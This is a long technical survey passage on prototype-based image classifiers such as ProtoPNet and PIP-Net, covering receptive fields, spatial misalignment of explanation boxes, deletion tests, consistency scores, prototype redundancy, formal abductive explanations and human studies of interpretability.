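For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, ProtoPNet's similarity map has 7 by 7 values, each corresponding to a cell of 32 by 32 pixels. If the highest similarity is in the second row and fifth column, the software assigns it to pixels 33 to 64 from the top and 129 to 160 from the left. It then expands the 49 values to 50,176, one for each pixel, by interpolating smoothly between the cells. Any detail in the resulting heat map that is finer than a cell comes from this interpolation.

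The box is determined by the top 5% of values in the stretched similarity map. These always cover about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 by 50 square, whether the network relied on a tiny spot or half the photograph. ProtoTree sets every cell except the highest-scoring one to zero before stretching the map, so its box always surrounds a single cell.

Both methods assume that a latent patch describes the pixels in its own cell. In a deep backbone, it can depend on many more.

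### How much of the photograph one latent patch can depend on

The pixels that can influence a latent patch are called its receptive field, and its width follows from the design of the backbone. In VGG16, one of the backbones used with ProtoPNet, each filter covers 3 by 3 positions of the grid below it, so every layer of filters widens the field by two grid steps. After each block of two or three layers, the network halves the grid, which doubles the number of pixels per step:

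| Block | Filter layers | Pixels per grid step after the block | Width of the receptive field in pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 212 |

Neighbouring latent patches are 32 pixels apart, but each can depend on a square 212 pixels wide. For the patch in the centre of the grid, that square covers 90% of the photograph, while the patch's grid cell covers 2%. In ResNet-34, the square is 899 pixels wide by the same calculation, so every pixel can influence every latent patch. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, note that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

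These widths are upper limits. A trained network may hardly use pixels far from the cell. To find out, researchers have to alter pixels and see how the match changes.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ran such a test on every test photograph in CUB. They took the prototype with the highest activation and drew its box, using the top 10% of values instead of 5%. Then they searched for the changes outside the box that would lower the activation most. The pixels inside the box stayed the same, so the activation could not fall if it depended only on them.

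It did fall in all four networks they tested, each with a ResNet-34 backbone:

| Network | Fall in activation | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The shift is the share of the two boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them, so 0% means the box stayed in place.

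The fall in activation is the clearest evidence of a problem. Accuracy could fall even if every box were correct, because altering the area outside a head prototype's box may alter the wing, which should change a wing prototype's activation.

The activation figures are hard to compare across networks, however, because they depend on the similarity formula. If d² rises from 0.01 to 0.03, ProtoPNet's score falls by 23%, assuming ε = 0.0001. Under ProtoTree's formula, which Xu-Darme and colleagues give as e^(−d²), the same change lowers the score by only 2%. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet did well mainly because of its formula, which projects a latent patch onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance.

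The test also searches for the worst case. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the largest change it permitted was over ten times what Hoffmann and colleagues allowed when they moved a head match to the stomach. So the test proves that pixels outside the box can influence a match, but not that they influence it much in an ordinary photograph.

The results with another backbone fit the arithmetic. With VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet's activation fell by 7.0% instead of 23.7%.

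Sacha and colleagues also reduced the problem through training. They covered random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise. They then passed each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalised any change in the similarity map. With both measures, ProtoPNet's activation fell by only 1.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed about the same, at 76.5%. The random rectangles alone reduced the fall to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. ProtoPool improved much less, with the fall in its activation shrinking from 11.2% to 8.4%. A wide receptive field therefore need not make the boxes unreliable, at least in some networks, but ordinary training does little to prevent this.

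### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the highlighted pixels. If a map ranks pixels correctly, deleting the top-ranked ones should sharply lower the similarity where the prototype matched. They deleted up to 2% of each photograph in steps of 0.1% and compared three rankings.

The first was the usual stretched map. The second, Smoothgrads, measures how strongly small changes to each pixel affect the similarity score, averaged over ten noisy copies of the photograph. The third, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), divides the similarity score among the inputs of each layer, working backwards until every pixel has a share.

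These are the percentages of the original similarity that remained on average over all the deletions, for test photographs and ResNet-50 backbones. Lower figures mean a more faithful map:

| Network and photographs | Stretched map | Smoothgrads | PRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71.0 | 66.0 | 60.5 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 95.0 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
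| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5 | 84.0 | 71.0 |

Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the stretched map had little effect on ProtoTree's match. The three methods differ least on cropped bird images, probably because the bird fills so much of the picture that even a random guess often hits it.

The stretched maps also made ProtoTree look worse than it was. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels fell on the bird. On the stretched maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes counted as background, but only 0.5% did with PRP. For the matching patches in test photographs, the figures were 51.9% and 0.5%. A user who edited the network based on its boxes might therefore remove a third of its prototypes needlessly. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier research in which ProtoPNet's imprecise maps had the opposite effect, hiding the network's reliance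 on an artefact unrelated to the task.

PRP may also be wrong about some prototypes. Smoothgrads classed 8.7% of ProtoTree's prototypes as background, and nobody knows the true figure. Deleting pixels produces unnatural pictures, so the researchers deleted no more than 2% of them. But in every network they tested, the pixels PRP found mattered more to the match than those the stretched map found.

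Finding which pixels produced a similarity score takes a separate procedure, such as PRP, which can be wrong like any other post-hoc method. Rudin's objection to post-hoc maps therefore applies to prototype networks too, which weakens the case that they are interpretable by design. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind are not explainable by design.

Some later researchers have changed how they draw prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* uses PRP, for example. Others still rely on the cell's position. In OPAL, Carretero and colleagues convert the position of the best-matching cell into pixel coordinates and treat the image patch there as the exact evidence for the prediction. But with their main backbone, ConvNeXt-Tiny, each cell can depend on the whole photograph, so OPAL shows which cell it used but not which pixels.

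### Consistency and stability scores

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores that many later papers report. Both need photographs in which people have marked the position of each body part, such as those in CUB, which cover 15 parts of a bird. For each test photograph of the prototype's class, the researchers enlarge the similarity map, place a fixed-size box around its highest point, and list the marked parts inside the box.

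The consistency score is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same part in most photographs. If the threshold is 80%, a prototype counts as consistent when, for example, its box contains the beak in 26 of a species' 30 test photographs, or 87%. The stability score measures how often the box contains exactly the same parts after the researchers add noise to the photograph. The noise can be random or crafted to disturb the map.

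Carretero and colleagues published these scores for CUB in 2026, using random noise and taking earlier results from the literature where they existed:

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

LucidPPN's lead in consistency may come partly from its training, which uses another model's outlines of object parts to align prototypes with those parts. Carretero and colleagues warn against generalising from these results, because CUB was the only one of their five datasets with part labels.

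Scores from different papers are not comparable. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a consistency of 56.0 for ProtoPNet on CUB, twice the figure in the table, and a stability of 42.0, compared with 56.7 in the table. Their own network, AMP, scored 76.8 for consistency and 49.2 for stability. They used larger photographs, which may explain some of the difference. They also report scores for Stanford Cars, but Carretero and colleagues say that dataset has no part labels, so it is unclear what those scores measure.

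Huang and colleagues found that networks with higher scores tended to be more accurate, but the link is not very close. When Carretero and colleagues removed two components from OPAL, its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, while consistency fell by 10.2 and stability by 10.8.

Even a perfect score would not show that the marked part caused the match. The box comes from the same stretched map that failed the deletion test, so the beak may be inside the box while the decisive pixels are outside it. Like PIP-Net's purity measure, the scores also do not distinguish a response to the part from a response to something else in the box. A prototype whose box always lands on empty background even gets a perfect stability score, because the box contains no parts before or after the noise is added. To test whether the beak caused the match, researchers would have to change only the beak.

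### Several prototypes on the same region

ProtoPNet gives each species ten prototypes, but its training error doesn't require them to represent different parts. If the wing is the best clue to a species, training can reduce the error by matching several prototypes to the wing. *Diverse by Design* shows an example for the American goldfinch, where five of the ten prototypes marked background and others marked nearly identical parts of the wing. The explanation then seems to offer several independent matches, but it counts the same evidence several times.

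Elhadri and colleagues trace much of this redundancy to the fixed number of prototypes per class. Later networks merge, share or remove prototypes, but according to the survey, nobody knows how to find the best number.

Jia and colleagues attribute near-identical prototypes to neural collapse, in which the features of each class tend to shrink towards their average late in training. Prototypes that stay close to those features then become nearly identical too. To prevent this, AMP requires the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular to each other and to have length 1. This means that the matrix U, whose columns are the prototypes, must satisfy UᵀU = I. The set of all such matrices is called a Stiefel manifold. Earlier networks only penalised similar prototypes, whereas AMP's constraint makes identical prototypes within a class impossible.

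Perpendicular prototypes can still match the same place. AMP scores a match by squaring the dot product of the latent patch and the prototype. Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the patch at the wing is (3, 4), and the patch at the head is (1, 2). The first prototype scores 9 at the wing and 1 at the head, and the second scores 16 at the wing and 4 at the head, so both match the wing best. Jia and colleagues recognise this and add two terms to the training error. One concentrates each prototype's map on a small area, and the other penalises maps that overlap.

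On CUB, removing the perpendicularity requirement lowered AMP's consistency from 76.8 to 65.0 and its accuracy from 88.4% to 85.2%. Removing the overlap penalty lowered consistency only to 74.6. The requirement therefore seems to help, but these figures do not measure how far apart the prototypes are in the photograph. In a small study, 50 participants rated AMP better overall than ProtoPNet and TesNet on three criteria, including how distinct the regions were.

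Carretero and colleagues measured the spread directly in OPAL, whose fixed prototypes are also perpendicular. For each test photograph, they counted how many different cells the five prototypes of the correct class selected. Their collapse score is 0% if the prototypes selected five different cells, 75% if they selected only two, and 100% if they all selected the same one.

With perpendicular prototypes alone, the average collapse score was between 72% and 94% on the five datasets. It fell to between 0.1% and 4.9% when the prototypes also had to compete for each cell through a softmax, as they do in the full network. Making the prototypes perpendicular was therefore not enough to make them match different cells. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since the collapsed version was slightly more accurate than the full network on the pet and dog datasets. However, a low collapse score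 is a modest achievement, because two prototypes that match neighbouring cells of the same wing count as fully separate.

*Diverse by Design* takes another approach, called DAPL, which puts a self-attention layer between the backbone and the prototypes to combine information from different positions. The layer has ten parallel units, called heads, one for each of a species' ten prototypes. An additional training term pushes the prototypes of different heads apart. A second, optional term uses outlines of the birds to penalise matches on the background.

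The paper measures the result with two scores between 0 and 1. Coverage is high if most prototypes fall on a marked body part and most parts have a prototype. Diversity is high if prototypes on the same part overlap little and the parts have similar numbers of prototypes. The results on CUB were:

| Network | Coverage | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.594 | 0.184 |
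| PixPNet | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with bird outlines | 0.596 | 0.427 |

DAPL spreads its prototypes better than ProtoPNet, but more than half of the gain in diversity came from the outlines, which many datasets lack. ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes after training, covered the body parts about as well as DAPL. PixPNet had the highest diversity but the lowest coverage, so neither score means much without the other. On a dataset of manipulated faces, DAPL's diversity ranged from 0.294 to 0.378 in the paper's table, compared with 0.312 for ProtoPNet. Separate heads do not guarantee distinct prototypes, according to the paper's appendix, although its title suggests that the design itself ensures diversity.

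The attention layer also makes the location of a match harder to interpret. At every position, each head outputs a weighted average of features from the whole grid, and DAPL compares its prototypes with these averages. A box on the beak marks the position where the average matched best, but the features in that average may come from the wing. Ten prototypes with boxes on ten different body parts could therefore all respond to the same wing stripe.

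## Whether the prototypes shown are enough to justify the decision

The displayed matches might not account for the decision, even if every box marked the right pixels and every match looked right to a person. ProtoPNet adds up the activations of all its prototypes, 2,000 on CUB, but usually shows only the strongest, about as many as there are prototypes per class. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations*, Soria and colleagues show that two photographs can have the same displayed matches but be assigned different classes. They also calculate how many matches a network would have to show to rule this out.

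### Two penguins with the same explanation

The paper illustrates the problem with an invented network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. The names in the table are only for the reader, since the prototypes a real network learns have no names.

| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Activation, first photograph | Activation, second photograph |
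| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first photograph gets 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 points for "emperor" and 5 + 80 + 30 = 115 for "royal", so the network predicts a royal penguin. If the network shows only its strongest match, the explanation is a royal beak with an activation of 8.

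The second photograph has the same strongest match with the same activation. But it also matches the emperor's beak and neck patch well, which brings "emperor" to 137 points while "royal" stays at 115. The network predicts an emperor penguin, although the explanation for the first photograph fits this one equally well.

The explanation also shows that the royal beak is the strongest match, so no other activation can exceed 8. In the worst case for "royal", the three prototypes that favour "emperor" all reach 8 and the royal crest is at 0. "Emperor" then wins by 216 to 120, so the royal beak alone does not guarantee a "royal" classification.

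Adding the second-strongest match, the emperor's neck patch at 3, limits the remaining three activations to at most 3. In the new worst case, the emperor beak and the black back reach 3 and the crest is again at 0. "Royal" then scores higher, 95 to 81, so the two strongest matches are enough to guarantee the prediction.

The second fact is the low activation for the wrong species. It helps justify the decision because a bird with a royal penguin's beak could still be classified as an emperor penguin if it matched the emperor prototypes well. The original explanation left out that this bird did not match them well.

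### Finding enough facts

An explanation is sufficient if every case that satisfies the facts it states receives the same prediction. Researchers in formal explainable AI, a field that uses mathematical proof to explain classifiers, call this an abductive explanation. For images, the facts are usually the values of particular pixels, and the network predicts the same class for any image with those values, whatever its other pixels are. People can't learn much from such a list of pixels, and finding one for a large network takes automated provers too long.

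Soria and colleagues instead use facts about the latent space and call the result an abductive latent explanation. Such an explanation is correct if every image whose latent patches satisfy the facts gets the same class. The simplest version, called top-k, consists of the k highest activations and the fact that no other activation exceeds the lowest of them. ProtoPNet's usual explanation has the same form, but its designers fixed k in advance.

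The algorithm for finding k sorts the prototypes by activation and starts with an empty explanation. It adds the prototype with the highest activation, then constructs the worst case for each rival class, as in the penguin example. If the predicted class c still beats a rival in that rival's worst case, the algorithm removes it from the list of rivals. It then adds the next prototype and checks the remaining rivals again, until none are left. A removed rival never returns to the list, because each added prototype only narrows the range of possible activations.

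For a head without constants, such as ProtoPNet's, the check comes down to one inequality. Let E be the set of stated prototypes, aⱼ the activation of prototype j, m the lowest stated activation, and wⱼc and wⱼk the prototype's weights for the two classes. The predicted class is safe from rival k if

Σ_{j in E} (wⱼc − wⱼk) aⱼ > m × Σ_{j not in E} max(0, wⱼk − wⱼc)

The left side is the lead that the stated prototypes give the predicted class. The right side is the most that the unstated prototypes could reduce that lead. With two facts, the penguin example has 80 − 30 = 50 on the left and 3 × (10 + 2) = 36 on the right. The difference of 14 is the lead of 95 over 81.

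The number of facts the algorithm needs depends heavily on how quickly the activations fall from one prototype to the next. If the emperor's neck patch had an activation of 4 instead of 3, the worst case after two facts would be 108 to 100 for "emperor", and the algorithm would need a third fact.

### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. These are the average numbers of prototypes that a top-k explanation needed:

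| Dataset | Prototypes in the network | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

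The network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, needed about 90% of its prototypes to guarantee a typical prediction. The average number of prototypes needed was below ten only on MNIST.

The researchers conclude that nearly all of these networks' original explanations, with ten prototypes each, are misleading. The averages don't quite establish this, because correct predictions on Stanford Cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, and ten or fewer may have been enough for many of them. The evidence is stronger for birds. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, reports that the ten strongest prototypes were never enough for another ProtoPNet trained on CUB. That network was only 68% accurate and needed 427 prototypes on average.

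In an ideal ProtoPNet, the ten highest activations would be enough to justify the decision. The head would keep its starting weights of 1 and −0.5, and those activations would belong to the ten prototypes of the predicted species. No prototype of another species could then have a higher activation than any of these ten, so no other species could score higher. If a real network needs hundreds of activations, either prototypes of other species rank among those of the predicted one, or training has made the weights uneven. The workshop paper suggests the first cause. Although ProtoPNet's training pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes, the latent space can end up so disorganised that the classes are not clearly separated. The researchers think this calls into question the claim that the network explains itself.

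The workshop paper says it would be dishonest to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable. It treats the length as a finding about the networks, not a defect of its method.

Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones on every dataset where the comparison was possible. On Stanford Cars, they needed more than eleven times as many. This is probably because the winning class usually has a smaller lead when the network is wrong, so the algorithm has to exclude more possibilities to guarantee that no other class could overtake it. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of the explanation to measure the network's uncertainty. The lead might also work and takes a single subtraction to compute, but they do not compare the two measures.

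For a user, this pattern is inconvenient. The explanations are longest for the predictions that most need checking.

### Using the distances between prototypes

Top-k explanations ignore where the prototypes are in the latent space. If two prototypes are far apart, a latent patch cannot be close to both, and an algorithm that uses this can rule out many worst cases. Soria and colleagues therefore developed two more methods, in which each fact is the distance between one latent patch and one prototype.

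One method uses the triangle inequality to limit how similar a patch can be to a prototype, without measuring the distance between them directly. Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from a royal-beak prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from an emperor-beak prototype. The patch must then be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the emperor-beak prototype, so its similarity to that prototype is at most 0.06 by ProtoPNet's formula.

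The other method combines several distances. If a patch is 5 away from each of two prototypes, and these are 6 apart, the patch must be 4 away from the point halfway between them. In a space with many dimensions, the patch could still be anywhere on a sphere, but this sphere is smaller than the spheres of radius 5 around the two prototypes. A third prototype that is 10 away from the midpoint must then be between 6 and 14 away from the patch. For each further distance, the algorithm computes a new enclosing sphere that is never larger than the last, whereas a further distance may add nothing with the triangle inequality.

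Both methods first add facts until the prediction is guaranteed. They then try removing each fact in turn, and keep it only if the proof fails without it. No fact in the final set is superfluous, though a different set might be smaller.

These methods show how much ignoring geometry inflates the top-k figures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backbone produces a single latent patch per image, so the two kinds of facts can be compared directly. Using the triangle inequality reduced the average number of facts needed from 41.4 to 8.7 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where the researchers tested it on only five images per class, it needed 323 facts, compared with 897 for top-k.

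With 49 patches per photograph, the advantage is harder to judge. An activation is a prototype's best match anywhere in the photograph, so a proof has to rule out better matches at the other positions. Correct predictions on CUB needed an average of 671 patch distances, against 217 activations with top-k. Soria and colleagues multiply the 217 by 49 for a fair comparison, because each activation limits the similarity at all 49 positions. By that count, far fewer distances are needed, but a reader would still have to go through three times as many entries. For the wrong predictions they examined on CUB, the method had to include all 98,000 possible pairs of patches and prototypes.

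### Comparing other designs

In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. The top-k algorithm needed hardly any change, since it uses only the activations and the head's weights. These are the results on CUB:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed on average | Share of the network's prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 15.7% |
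| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 | 4.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 30.5% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 2.3% |

PIP-Net needed 18 prototypes where ProtoPNet needed 314, but it was about one point less accurate. The number of prototypes in its explanations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38, so some photographs needed many more than 18.

Nauta and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its classification head, whose weights are mostly zero and never negative. During training, they set every weight below 0.001 to zero. The inequality shows why such a head should help. In ProtoPNet, every prototype slightly influences every class, and these small influences can add up. Suppose 1,900 unstated prototypes each favour a rival by only 0.01 per unit of activation, and their activations can be as high as 2. Together they could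 give the rival 38 points, more than three times what the woodpecker's head and wing contributed to its species. In PIP-Net, nearly all of these differences are exactly zero, so almost none of the unstated prototypes can affect the comparison.

Non-negative weights also ensure that no unstated prototype can lower the score of the predicted class. An explanation that lists every prototype with a positive weight for that class therefore determines its score exactly. Soria and colleagues use this in another method for PIP-Net, which starts from that list and then bounds the scores of rival classes. Suppose the predicted species has 12 points and a rival has two prototypes with a weight of 8 each. PIP-Net's activations cannot exceed 1, so the rival could reach 16. If the explanation adds that one of the two has an activation of only 0.1, the rival can reach at most 8.8 and cannot overtake the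 predicted species.

This method needed 30 prototypes for the 37 breeds of cats and dogs, 103 for the 102 kinds of flowers, and about 216 for the 200 bird species. That is roughly one per class, presumably because most rival classes take at least one prototype to exclude. A top-k explanation can be much shorter because it sets an upper limit on all the remaining activations at once. On CUB, it lists 18 activations and states that none of PIP-Net's other 750 prototypes has an activation above the lowest of these. That statement is easy to understand, but checking it requires looking at all 750.

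The comparison is less favourable to PIP-Net on other datasets. With top-k, it needed 131 prototypes for cats and dogs, while ProtoPNet needed 99. The paper describes PIP-Net's explanations as the shortest on all three datasets. But TesNet needed only 4.4% of its prototypes for cats and dogs, or about 16 if it had ten per breed, while PIP-Net's best method needed 30. So a sparse head is not the only way to get short explanations, and with top-k it does not always produce them.

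No experiment in the paper changed only the head, because the networks also differ in how they measure similarity, how many prototypes they have and how finely they divide the image. The results come from only one trained network per design and dataset, though networks of the same design can vary. Three ProtoPNets trained on CUB for this line of research needed 239, 314 and 427 prototypes on average. A difference as large as that between 18 and 314 probably reflects more than this variation, but the difference between TesNet and ProtoPool may not.

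Removing redundant prototypes after training would also shorten the explanations. Soria and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the share of prototypes that each explanation uses. But the absolute number matters more to someone who has to read the explanation. A designer could halve the share by adding prototypes that the head doesn't use until there are twice as many, and the explanation would be just as long. ProtoPool has the highest share in the table because it has only about 220 prototypes, yet its explanations are about a fifth as long as ProtoPNet's.

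### Why the numbers may be too high

In the penguin example, the worst case after one fact is that an emperor beak and a royal beak both match at 8. Perhaps no photograph of a penguin could produce these activations, but the top-k algorithm includes this case because it lets each activation vary independently within its limits. It may therefore require facts that exclude only impossible photographs.

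Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, analyse this problem for classifiers in general. One of their examples is a rule that answers yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. Without the background knowledge that men cannot be pregnant, a sufficient explanation of a "no" has to state that the person is a man and is not pregnant. If the explanation need only cover possible cases, "a man" is enough. They prove that any minimal sufficient explanation that ignores such constraints contains an explanation, possibly shorter, that is sufficient for all possible cases.

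The penguin network shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that whenever the royal beak has an activation of 8, the emperor's beak and neck patch never exceed 3. Then "royal" wins by 120 to 116 even in the worst case. The royal beak alone would guarantee the prediction, so the original explanation would have been sufficient.

The distance-based methods exclude some impossible cases, and the reduction from 41.4 to 8.7 facts on CIFAR-10 suggests that many of the facts in top-k explanations serve only to exclude them. But even these methods allow any latent patch consistent with the stated distances, including patches the backbone could not produce from an image. Some limits also had to be widened slightly to allow for errors in how standard software computes distances. The figure of 239 activations for CUB is therefore what this kind of proof requires, and a proof covering only real photographs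 could require far fewer.

Nobody can write down a rule for which latent vectors come from real photographs, so the true number is hard to find. Cooper and Amgoud consider checking an explanation only against the cases in a dataset, which takes much less computation. Explanations based on exact prototype activations would pass this test too easily, because an activation of exactly 3.954 may occur in only one photograph of the dataset and would then count as sufficient by itself. The test could be informative only if the explanations used ranges, such as "between 3.5 and 4.5".

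Shorter explanations can also be worse. Cooper and Amgoud give another example, in which a classifier uses only one feature, but a constraint links it to a second. A statement about the second feature can then be a sufficient explanation, even though the classifier never uses that feature. For example, if every raven in the possible photographs had a dark tail, an explanation might mention the tail of a bird that the network recognised by its beak. Cooper and Amgoud avoid this by preferring explanations that cover as many possible cases as they can, but these are harder to compute.

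### Whether an explanation has to be sufficient

One could also object that a guarantee is too much to ask, since an incomplete explanation misleads only people who think it is complete. When a birdwatcher says that a bird is a raven because of its hooked beak, nobody concludes that every bird with such a beak is a raven.

People often want to know what would have changed the decision. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines abductive and contrastive explanations for networks that consist of an encoder and a head, using human concepts instead of prototypes. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose presence or absence would have to change for the prediction to change.

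By this standard, ProtoPNet's explanation of the first penguin does well. If the activation of the royal beak were 0 instead of 8, the score for "royal" would fall from 115 points to 35, below the 47 points for "emperor". The beak was therefore decisive for this photograph, though it would not be enough for every photograph that has it. Soria and colleagues call contrastive explanations a natural extension of their work.

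Concepts would be easier to read than activations, but checking whether they are sufficient takes more computation because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of concepts. With 20 concepts that can each be present or absent, testing whether five of them are sufficient could require checking 32,768 combinations of the other 15.

A guarantee matters more when someone has to justify a decision to the person it affects. Soria and colleagues cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain decisions of high-risk AI systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. An applicant could reasonably object if another person had been given the same reasons for the opposite decision.

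### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the steps from the latent patches to the class. It gives a more precise account of the part of the network that could already be inspected, but the network as a whole remains only partially interpretable. In the workshop paper, Soria and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations assume the backbone encodes the image properly.

This assumption fails for the photograph that Hoffmann and colleagues altered so that a head prototype matched the bird's stomach. A sufficient explanation of the network's prediction could include the head prototype's high activation. The proof would be valid, because the network assigns the predicted class to every image that satisfies the stated facts. But a reader who took the activation to mean that the network had found the bird's head would be wrong.

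## What people can read from prototypes, and where expert knowledge is needed

A list of activations that guarantees a prediction is useful only to someone who can tell what the activations stand for. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested three parts of this ability: recognising what a prototype shows, agreeing that it resembles the matched part of a photograph, and predicting the network's output. People can do one without the others; participants predicted ProtoPNet's output correctly 96% of the time but saw a resemblance in only 40% of its matches.

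### Early tests with lay people

The closest forerunner of this study was HIVE, a set of tests that Kim and colleagues published in 2022. Its participants rated, among other things, how similar ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes looked to their matches in bird photographs. According to Davoodi and colleagues, HIVE also found poor similarity between prototypes and matches, and found that people could follow ProtoTree's decision tree. But they consider its design unreliable because participants had to grade vague qualities on fine scales, which different people understand differently. Participants also saw ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the heat map leaves out, and did not see the activations, so they had less information than the network's final layer.

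Davoodi and colleagues instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make simple choices. They admitted only workers who answered all seven questions on a test correctly. They trained six prototype networks, all with a ResNet-18 backbone, on CUB, Stanford Cars and seven ImageNet categories of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They outlined the area where the heat map was above 70% rather than drawing rectangles.

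To test whether people recognised the prototypes, they showed two at a time from different networks. Participants had to imagine someone pointing to the outlined region and saying that the picture showed a bird, say, because of this part. They could accept one prototype, both or neither. For the matches, participants saw two pairs of pictures, each with a prototype beside the region it had matched, and chose the pairs whose regions showed similar things. To test prediction, the researchers listed the ten strongest matches for a photograph, with their relative scores and a number standing for each prototype's class, and asked which class the network had chosen. These are the results in percent:

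| Network | Prototype accepted | Match judged similar | Output predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Accepting a prototype takes little understanding. Someone can agree that a bird's head is a good reason to say "bird" without knowing which property of the head the network responds to. Acceptance also guarantees little. For example, participants accepted nine out of ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches.

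The matches did poorly in every network, even though the researchers had picked the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction. For comparison, they included ACE, a method that groups image segments by their features without building a classifier. Participants judged two segments from the same ACE group similar in 30.6% of cases, about as often as they did a ProtoPool prototype and its match. The percentages may be somewhat too low because participants always saw two pairs side by side, and some may have chosen only the better pair when both were acceptable.

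Participants could have achieved their high prediction scores without understanding the network. The researchers told them to look at the class numbers and consider how similar and how frequent the prototypes were. Anyone who added up the similarity scores for each class number would usually get the right answer without looking at the pictures. The researchers also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes alone produced the same prediction as the full set. Only 12% of ProtoPool's predictions on birds passed this filter, rising to 39% when 100 of its 202 prototypes were kept instead of ten. ProtoPool's prototypes also belong to several classes each, so participants saw three class numbers per prototype, which made the sum harder.

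ProtoPNet kept most of its predictions when Davoodi and colleagues used only ten prototypes and ignored the other activations. This is compatible with the result of Soria and colleagues, who needed hundreds of prototypes for a guarantee because they assumed worst-case values for the other activations.

By one of Molnar's definitions, a model is interpretable if a person can predict its result. ProtoPNet does well by this definition if the person has the network's scores. The matches between the image and the prototypes matter more for understanding why the network made a decision. The results therefore fit the view that only the final step is interpretable.

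Reducing the number of prototypes doesn't solve the problem. With one prototype for each of the seven ImageNet categories, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy, and a person could quickly look through all seven. But the prototypes looked very unlike the image regions they matched. Training only requires an image to be closer to the right prototype than to the others, and with seven broad categories a network can meet that requirement even when the prototypes don't visibly resemble the regions they match.

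### Finding a part in a new photograph

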